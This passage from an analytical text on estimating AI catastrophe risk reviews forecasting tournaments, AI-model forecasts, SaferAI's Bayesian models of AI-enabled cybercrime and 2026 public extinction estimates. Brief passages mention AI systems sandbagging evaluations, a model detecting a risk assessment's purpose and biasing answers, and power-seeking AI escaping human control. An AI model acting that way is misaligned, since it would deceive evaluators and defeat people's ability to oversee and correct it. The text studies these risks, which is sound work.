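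Conditional trees are a way to find such questions. Each tree branches on events that could come before a long-run outcome, and gives the probability of each event and the probability of the outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would most change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it happened or didn't.

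The researchers scored each question as a percentage of the most that any question could reveal, which is what someone would learn from an oracle that knew whether AI would cause extinction. They then compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites:

- The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%.
- The second, about AI systems depriving many people in a country of their assets, votes or freedom of movement, scored 3.6%.
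- The best question from the websites, about success in aligning highly advanced AI, scored 0.28%.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new questions were nine times as informative on average. The method seems to work, but with only eight judges the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The scores also depend on how people expect to react to news. A sceptic may say that a disaster would raise their estimate tenfold, then find reasons to dismiss it when it happens. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this as the questions start to resolve in 2030.

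Analysts can use conditional trees to identify which early events to watch, and each forecaster commits in advance to what those events would mean, but this doesn't make the long-run estimate valid.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had put on the results that AI systems actually achieved:

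| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row. Dividing their probability by the superforecasters' in each row gives ratios from about 2 to 4, which multiply to 65. The four results are not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by closer to 3 to 1 than the 65 to 1 that independent results would give. Todd's comparison put the two groups in the same order, and those who had expected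 too much were mostly leaders of AI companies, who were not far off.

On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so their success on AI may partly reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of the subject.

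Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, equivalent to the third percentile.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. They are no help with human extinction, because a rule that predicts no change has been right every year so far and would stay right until extinction happened.

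The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. The medians may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median could not remove an error that most participants shared, such as expecting AI to improve too slowly.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run estimates deserve more trust. But the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

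This result undercuts a common argument for the superforecasters' lower numbers, that everyone should be sceptical about AI risk because good forecasters are. It equally undercuts any claim that the experts' higher numbers come from better forecasting in general. The result doesn't show that the two sides are equally likely to be right, or that skill is irrelevant to long-run questions.

Scores on 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, and the luck in them weakens any correlation with worry. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in scores comes from skill. The expected correlation between scores and worry is 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the test would probably miss it. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, so comparing them can't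 show how much weight their estimates should get relative to those of poor forecasters.

The overall score also mixes very different subjects. Accuracy about the price of hydrogen may have nothing to do with judgement about AI. The AI questions are more relevant, and the more worried group did better on them. But they were about capabilities, so they bear mainly on the early steps of a chain, such as whether people will be able to build very powerful systems. The two sides in the later debate already agreed about that. None of the AI results in the table tested whether such systems would seek power or whether people could stop them.

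Analysts can test one early step by itself. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) did this for biological risk, with forecasts of when language models would match virologists on a test. Anyone can check those forecasts by giving the models the test. A forecaster whose date is too late has misestimated one parameter, how soon the danger could begin. But the check doesn't test estimates of the next parameter, the chance that someone who has such a model will cause an epidemic.

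More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Researchers will then be able to check whether forecasters who were more accurate over eight years tended to hold a particular view of the long run, though eight years is far shorter than the 78 from 2022 to 2100.

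### Slow and rapid progress

The tournament's forecasts stopped changing in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead gives experts new questions every few months. In the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked them for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

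The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The last column comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and from the answers the panel gave without a scenario.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow | No scenario |
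|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 5% |

The institute's headline was that rapid progress means a roughly fivefold increase in risk. The ratio is about five for 2050 and 2100, but 12.5 for 2030. These ratios don't show how much risk speed itself adds, because rapid progress may be more likely when companies and governments are racing each other, and the race itself could be dangerous.

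To get an overall probability, an analyst has to weight each conditional answer by the chance of its scenario, as Ord and colleagues did for sound and flawed arguments. If progress could only be slow or rapid, with a 25% chance of being rapid, the total for 2050 would be 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%, which matches the panel's answer. But matching the panel's totals for 2030 and 2100 takes a 24% and a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, respectively. The chance should be the same for all three dates, because the scenarios always describe the world in 2030. Futures between slow and rapid progress could explain the mismatch, as could the use of medians.

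As with Carlsmith's premises, medians can cause a mismatch even when every forecaster combines the numbers correctly. Here are three invented forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Second forecaster | 60% | 1% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Third forecaster | 20% | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Median | 20% | 1% | 5% | 3.4% |

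Combining the medians of the first three columns in the same way gives 1.8%, but the median total is 3.4%. The first forecaster thinks rapid progress is unlikely but very dangerous, while the second thinks it is likely but less dangerous. Taking the median of each column separately loses these combinations. Calculating each person's total before taking the median avoids this. The institute did something similar for AI's share of all catastrophic risk. It calculated each respondent's share and then reported the median, which was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

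The institute mistakenly reported 23% as the panel's probability of rapid progress, although the experts had answered a different question. A reader could also easily use that figure as the weight, because it is close to the weight that fits the 2030 and 2050 rows.

The panel gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2050 and 5% by 2100, while the tournament's AI experts gave 5% and 12% in 2022. The difference is poor evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two groups contain different people and the tournament's group was very small.

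### Forecasts from AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, in which AI models make the forecasts. It uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each family. Each week, every model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and the institute publishes the median of the four.

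At launch, the models estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are two to three times the human panel's. For 2050, the individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The institute's case for using AI models rests partly on their record. In July 2026 one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that the next task is to learn how far this success extends to other kinds, including conditional ones. A chain of risk estimates consists almost entirely of conditional questions. The models' record, like the superforecasters', therefore leaves doubt about whether accuracy on ordinary questions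 carries over to such a chain, and the tournament gives no reason to assume that it does.

Four models also provide fewer than four independent estimates. They have probably learned from much of the same text, including human estimates of AI risk, and they can find the panel's numbers online. Agreement between the models and the panel would therefore be weak evidence that either is right.

One clear advantage of AI models is that they don't get tired, so an analyst can ask them for hundreds of related probabilities, check whether the answers are coherent, and repeat a question in several wordings. Karger said of the human forecasts that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Wording mattered when members of the public answered in odds instead of percentages, and with AI models researchers can at least measure such effects easily.

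### Checking smaller harms first

AIRO also covers harms much smaller than a global catastrophe, including those caused by epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their users' intentions. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees covering smaller harms as an advantage because people can observe them, and they might reveal something about the larger risks.

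LEAP has a question of this kind with a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction in the 2022 tournament but slightly more worried about this smaller event, so their low numbers for the worst outcomes don't come from a belief that AI is harmless.

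Forecasters also estimated when such an event would happen, if it ever did, and gave a one in four chance that it would be by 2031. If the experts' medians are treated as one person's views, the chance of an event by 2031 is about 0.25 × 62%, or 16%. An event by then would be only mildly surprising and its absence would not be surprising, so a useful test needs many questions like this one, across different kinds of harm.

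Even a perfect record on smaller harms would leave part of the estimate untested. An AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity would also pass the lower threshold, so its probability is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(major harm) × P(catastrophe given major harm).

The panel gave 62% for major harm by 2050 and 2% for catastrophe, so the second factor is about 3%. If the record shows that the 62% should be 90%, and the 3% stays the same, the probability of catastrophe rises only from 2% to 2.9%. But if the 3% should have been 0.3% or 30%, the probability of catastrophe changes by a factor of ten, and counting smaller accidents can't directly show which figure is right. Extrapolating from small harms to very large ones has the same weakness as extending the curve of terrorist attacks to human extinction.

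Some conditional forecasts will never be scored. In the same wave, experts predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2028 would be $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figures can test only the forecast whose scenario occurs, and neither if progress falls in between. Every conditional probability in a chain can likewise be tested only if its condition occurs. For example, nobody can score a forecast of what people would do about a power-seeking AI system until such a system exists.

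## Models of AI-enabled cybercrime: expert and machine estimates for each step

Cybercrime happens often enough to leave records, so a model of it needs guesses mainly for what AI adds. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published nine such models. Each one splits a type of attack into steps, assigns a number to every step and combines the numbers, much as Rasmussen's team did for reactors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine models, and the estimates for the other eight came from a language model simulating experts.

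### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Each model produces an expected loss in dollars:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

With invented values of 200 criminal groups, 10 attempts each, a 3% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, the loss is $30 million a year. The analysts reach their own figures in six steps:

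1. They choose the scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations, and they kept nine, from an amateur's email fraud to espionage by a leading state.
2. They break each scenario into the four inputs above, and split the probability of success into stages that an attacker has to complete.
3. They estimate a baseline for every input, meaning its value without AI, from crime statistics, past cases and an expert's review.
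4. They pick a measurable sign of AI ability for each input. All of these signs come from two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for hacking, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. They ask experts how each input would change if criminals had an AI system that could do tasks of a given difficulty.
6. They turn the answers into ranges and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation.

The baseline statistics are less reliable than they sound, because attackers and victims publish little, especially about failed attacks. Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers would notice mistakes by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. The test was a good idea, but it involved only one reviewer, and a false number is easier to spot than one that is merely too high. They also concede that reviewers who see a finished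 model may shift their own estimates towards its figures.

The human experts worked on a model of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal its data and demand payment. They reconsidered six stages of the attack, with baseline probabilities of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and about 30%, which multiply to 3.3%. If AI raised each probability by a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%, the product would rise by 77%. The product can grow at most about 30-fold, because no stage can exceed 100%, but the number of attacks and the damage they do have no such limit.

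### The Bayesian network and the simulation

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In SaferAI's networks, the variables at the top are the hardest benchmark tasks that an AI system can complete, and arrows run from them to the other inputs. An analyst sets these tasks, and the network gives the yearly damage for an AI system of that ability.

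The model combines the probabilities of an attack's stages using the product rule, which requires each probability to be conditional on success at all earlier stages. The experts conditioned each estimate only on success at the stage just before it. This shortcut is valid if nobody can complete a stage without having completed all the earlier ones, because success at one stage then implies success at every stage before it. Murray and colleagues point out that the stages need not follow the order of a real attack. When they don't, the shortcut can give the wrong product.

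Some stages offer a choice of methods. If two independent methods each have a 30% chance of working, an attacker who can try both succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 51%, compared with 30% for an attacker who can try only one. For simplicity, the team set the "leak" term, which would account for routes that nobody listed, to zero. As in a fault tree, the model therefore gives a missing route no chance of succeeding.

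Each expert's best guess and range then become a curve. For probabilities, the team uses beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1 and so avoid the impossible values that a lognormal curve can produce. For counts and dollars it uses a related curve, the PERT distribution, with a minimum a, a peak m, a maximum b and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's curves and calculates the damage. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids combining different people's answers into imaginary respondents, as Bates's simulation did. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so those with a record of accuracy get no extra weight.

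A PERT distribution has a fixed maximum, so it excludes very rare, very large losses above that value. Murray and colleagues think damage per attack probably has a tail of such losses, and they recommend modelling it separately.

### Nine experts and 50 questions

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each was asked to estimate ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, 50 questions in all. Following the IDEA protocol, the experts answered each question with four numbers (the two ends of a range, a best guess and a stated confidence), discussed the results in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered again. An expert who completed both rounds therefore supplied about 400 numbers, along with written reasons.

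In a typical question, the experts assumed that a certain task was the hardest an AI system could do reliably (more than nine times in ten). They then estimated how likely a criminal group with that system would be to complete one stage of an attack. They were encouraged to consider what else such a system could probably do.

Someone who disagrees with eight well-informed colleagues should usually be less sure of their answer. To test whether the experts were, the team compared the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The rank correlation would be 1 if an expert's widest ranges always went with their most unusual answers, and about 0 if there was no connection. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so at least one expert was about as confident when far from the group as when close to it.

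This is not evidence that the expert was wrong, because the only person in a group who understands a question should give a narrow range far from everyone else's. Murray and colleagues accept that all nine could be far from the truth. Seed questions like Cooke's could have helped to distinguish insight from overconfidence.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If a stage already succeeds 80% of the time, everyone who expects AI to help must answer between 80% and 100%. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. The experts also disagreed about how criminals would behave. Some expected AI to bring in new groups, while others thought that the main obstacle to entering cybercrime is the need for a criminal reputation, which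 AI can't supply.

Two of the nine experts gave odd answers. One put an input at a third of its baseline, which would mean that help from AI makes criminals much less effective. The team suspects this expert overlooked the baseline. The other gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability on one input. The simulation picks each expert equally often, so one expert's mistake affects a ninth of the draws for that input.

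### Experts played by a language model

Estimating the inputs for one model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a researcher in AI security. They instructed it to analyze the benchmark task, make a first estimate, check for overconfidence and give a final estimate. They left out a second round because it had made little difference in early trials. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

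The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model, so that it could compare them with the human ones:

| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Quantities | Up to 70% lower |
| Spread of answers within the group | Smaller |
| Increase in total risk due to AI | Smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |

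The large gap in the last row can come from the smaller gaps above it. If the simulated experts' estimates were 6% too low for each of the six stages, the probability of success would be 31% too low. If their estimates were 70% lower for two quantities that are multiplied together, the product would be about one-eleventh as large.

The match on probabilities is also less impressive than it looks, because both groups saw the same baselines and had little room to disagree on the stages where those were high. A program that always repeated the baseline might also have come fairly close to the human experts, but the team doesn't report that comparison.

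Even perfect agreement would not show that the estimates are valid, because nobody knows the right answers. Murray and colleagues report that, in an earlier test, the simulated estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. The two groups differed, so the match doesn't show which was right. The simulated experts, like the AI forecasters in AIRO, have learned from human writing and may share its errors.

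Other tests checked whether the simulated experts were consistent. For AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, estimates based on one benchmark were within 3.6 percentage points of those based on the other. In the larger study, however, the simulated experts sometimes expected less help from an AI system that could do a harder task, even though their instructions said it could also do all the easier ones. The human experts avoided this inconsistency, perhaps partly because they saw all the tasks at once and could make their estimates rise with difficulty.

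The five simulated specialists were all the same language model with different instructions, so they may have agreed closely only because the characters were too similar. The human experts' estimates of total risk had longer tails when the imagined AI was more capable, as one would expect for systems that nobody has seen. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern, which is a serious fault in a method meant to forecast the effects of future AI.

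Jackson and colleagues also point out that the method is circular, because the tool estimating the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable model might detect the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. They still think the approach deserves testing because so few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well.

### What the nine models found

With the AI systems of autumn 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur email fraud had the largest increase. An AI system that could do the hardest benchmark tasks would raise expected damage further.

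In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But some of the reduction came from the shape of their ranges. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline for some input has a most likely value of 10, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 100. Its mean is (1 + 40 + 100) / 6 = 23.5. If an expert estimates that AI will raise the most likely value to 12, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 20, the mean becomes (5 + 48 + 20) / 6 = 12.2. The most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the mean has almost halved because the maximum is so much lower.

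In the human experts' results for ransomware, by contrast, the mean is so far above the median that more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes fall below the mean. The headline increase therefore depends heavily on a minority of very high outcomes.

The team used Shapley values, which divide a total fairly among its causes, to find which inputs drove the increases. When the inputs are multiplied together, each one's share is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total's growth factor. If AI doubles the number of attackers, multiplies the chance of success by 1.6 and attempts per attacker by 1.25, and leaves damage per success unchanged, the total grows fourfold. The number of attackers then accounts for 50% of the increase, the chance of success for 34%, attempts for 16% and damage for none. In SaferAI's models, the largest contributor varied, but it was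 never the number of attempts per attacker.

An input can account for much of the increase without being the main source of uncertainty about it. To measure how much each input contributed to the uncertainty, the team used sensitivity analysis, comparing the full distribution of yearly damage with the distribution when that input was held fixed. The larger the difference, the more the input contributed. All four inputs contributed about equally, so knowing any one of them exactly would leave most of the uncertainty. In the Drake equation, by contrast, the range for the origin of life alone accounted for most of the uncertainty.

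Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can still help with comparisons, such as which stage of an attack defenders should concentrate on. They are right about the exact numbers, but the comparisons need caution too. The Reactor Safety Study's ranking of dangers could still be right if its errors affected every danger equally, but the simulated experts' errors may be uneven. The simulated experts matched the humans on probabilities but gave much lower quantities, which could make extra attackers and extra attempts look less important than they are.

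### From benchmark scores to crime

Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. Turning the score into a change in crime is the weakest step in SaferAI's models, because no data link capability scores to changes in crime. A controlled trial could compare attackers with and without AI, but nobody can run one on a foreign intelligence service, and a trial can test only existing AI systems.

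Cybench consists of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has about 40 real software flaws. Neither tests persuasion, yet the largest increase in the study was for email fraud, which depends on it, so the simulated experts must have relied on general knowledge of what AI can write. Several of the human experts also found it hard to infer from coding tasks whether an AI system would negotiate well in the last stage of the ransomware attack, getting the victim to pay.

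Setting the network to match a real AI system requires another assumption. The experts imagined a system that can do every task up to some difficulty and almost none beyond it, but real systems fail some easy tasks and complete some harder ones. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from a system that had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The team added up these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks, starting from the easiest, had ranks that fit within that total. The first 14 add up to 105 and a 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had done only two of those and three much harder ones.

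The human experts had considered only five of the BountyBench tasks, so the team looked for the hardest of these within the first 14. The paper ranks the task the team chose 13th in one passage and 16th in another. If 16th is right, the team should have chosen the task ranked 3rd, and the human estimates for current AI describe a system that is too capable.

The scores are also old. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and in autumn 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those it attempted. If scores had kept rising at the 2025 pace, a system would have solved every task by summer 2026. As of December 2026, the models' "state of the art" setting therefore describes AI that is more than a year out of date. For inputs tied to Cybench, the setting for an AI system that can do the hardest tasks probably describes current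 AI better. The top BountyBench score was only 12.5%, but it was already out of date in 2025 because the public ranking lacked newer systems.

Once AI systems can solve nearly every task in a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer measure their progress. Jackson and colleagues describe saturation as a growing problem for AI benchmarks, and SaferAI's own rules require benchmarks that are not saturated. Replacing a benchmark takes a lot of work because the experts' estimates refer to its particular tasks, so they would have to make new estimates.

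The models also share a source of error because they all rely on the same two benchmarks. If testers fail to bring out everything a system can do, or the system deliberately performs badly (known as sandbagging), the estimates in every model will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect uncertainty about this to outweigh uncertainty about any other input once it is included in the networks.

The models also assume that criminals can get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't use AI to improve their own methods. Both simplifications probably push the estimates up.

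### Ten inputs and 45 correlations

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop at which 22 experts discussed what such models still lack. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so the paper is partly a list of problems with their own method.

One problem is that the inputs may be correlated. Most current models treat them as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five inputs have 10 possible correlations and ten inputs have 45.

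Ignoring correlation between the inputs causes a larger error when there are more inputs. If ten inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 2, a correlation of only 0.2 between every pair raises the uncertainty of their product from a factor of 9 to a factor of 39.

SaferAI's models account for some of the ways in which the inputs rise together, because each draw uses one expert's answers throughout and all the answers depend on the AI's benchmark scores. But the models omit other links, such as the tendency a higher chance of success should have to attract more criminals. Because a positive correlation raises the mean of a product, this omission makes the estimate of expected damage too low.

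Analysts could ask experts about dependence directly, as Bamber and colleagues did for the ice sheets. But asking 45 extra questions at each of five levels of AI ability would add 225 guesses. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in such additions may defeat the purpose of making them, and see this as a good reason to use fewer inputs.

### Checking the models against events

Insurers can test a model of flood damage against records of past floods. The workshop's participants saw no equivalent for AI catastrophes, and even for ordinary cybercrime, sources differ widely on how much damage was done. It is also becoming harder to observe what criminals can do without AI, because they are adopting it without announcing it.

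Researchers can partly check a model by giving novices a hacking task with and without AI and comparing the improvement with the model's estimate for that stage. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before such trials take place. One of their models already predicts that once AI can do all of BountyBench, the number of attacks per group that both lock files and steal data will rise enough for security companies to notice. The absence of such a rise would count against the model, but the cause of a rise would be harder to establish because AI systems and criminal habits are changing at the same time.

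The workshop also discussed tests of a model's internal stability. An analyst might find that a doubtful input can vary widely without changing the result much, so an error there matters less. These tests show where mistakes would affect the result most, but a stable model can still be wrong.

### Several models in place of one

Many participants expected the field to need several models. A regulator checking whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold needs a different model from a company choosing the best defence. Comparing models with different structures can also reveal their assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank the same safeguard as more valuable, and that ranking may be all a decision requires.

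Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where analysts average several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models lack the steady supply of outcomes that makes this weighting possible for weather, so their weights would be another set of guesses. Agreement among the models would also mean little if they all used the same benchmarks and simulated experts.

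The main alternative to SaferAI's approach in the workshop paper is a proposal that Krystal Jackson also worked on. It uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat exceeds a preset limit, which could trigger an audit or a pause in releasing the system. The network represents the wider set of conditions that make attacks dangerous, rather than following one attack from start to finish, and it includes defences, which SaferAI's models mostly leave out. This makes the model more complex, since a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate probabilities. A standard Bayesian network also can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other, because its arrows can't form loops.

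Wisakanto and colleagues' probabilistic risk assessment for AI focuses more on finding dangers than on measuring them. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and possible areas of harm. They trace paths forward from the system and backward from the harm, then place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions. This reduces the chance of missing a scenario, although Murray and colleagues think the number of scenarios could become overwhelming. The bands are also too coarse to show whether a safeguard has cut expected damage by a third.

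The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't specify which of these methods to use. Signatories that make the most advanced models agree to model systemic risks, which means working out how harm could happen, and to estimate those risks. They include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what qualifies. Companies using very different methods can therefore each claim to comply.

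## "More than 10%" in September 2026: whether such numbers should guide policy

The AI risk estimate that drew the most attention in 2026 was one sentence on social media by Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (getting AI systems to act on human goals and values) at the AI company Anthropic. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger said Coxon was right. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to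 find one.

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Hubinger's number was not new, since Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, had long put the risk at 10–20%. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, so some people took the post for a blunder and others for marketing. Others in the field agreed with the warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

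The estimate changed as it spread. Maxwell's headline drops the "more than", and the article's opening adds "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post. According to the summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, Hubinger warned that the company believes AI could kill everyone within a decade. The post uses "we" only for the belief that AI could kill everyone, and the decade and the percentage are Hubinger's own. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) combines "10% chance" with "could", so it might mean a 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, which is a much weaker claim.

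### Event, deadline, conditions, derivation and range

To assess such a number, a reader needs to know what event it refers to, by when, under what conditions, how the forecaster reached it and how uncertain it is. Hubinger's post gives only the event and the time frame. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks estimating the chance of annihilation is useless but credits Hubinger with making the event clear. Many other forecasters leave it unclear. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios reports even Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of human extinction, while Fortune reports it as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe".

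| | Probability | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade | None stated |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction or catastrophe, depending on the report | None reported | None reported |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | None reported |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government exists | One year | Nobody slows AI development |

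Christiano's estimate, from an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), concerns what AI will be able to do, not whether it will do it, though it looks the most alarming of the four. It is the only one with a stated event, deadline and condition.

Deadlines are easy to confuse. Coxon wrote of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, so most of the 10% presumably falls later. Deadlines also allow forecasts to be compared. When Harford wrote about the Automated AI Risk Outlook, its AI models, which update their forecasts every week, gave a less than 5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. AI killing everyone by 2036 would be such a catastrophe,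 so it can't be more likely, and either Hubinger or the models must be wrong.

The conditions behind a risk estimate matter most to a policymaker. Suppose Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% and accounts for a 50% chance that governments will slow AI development, which would cut the risk to 2%. The risk without a slowdown is then 18%, because the average of 2% and 18% is 10%. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs the 2% and the 18%, and can't work them out from the 10% alone.

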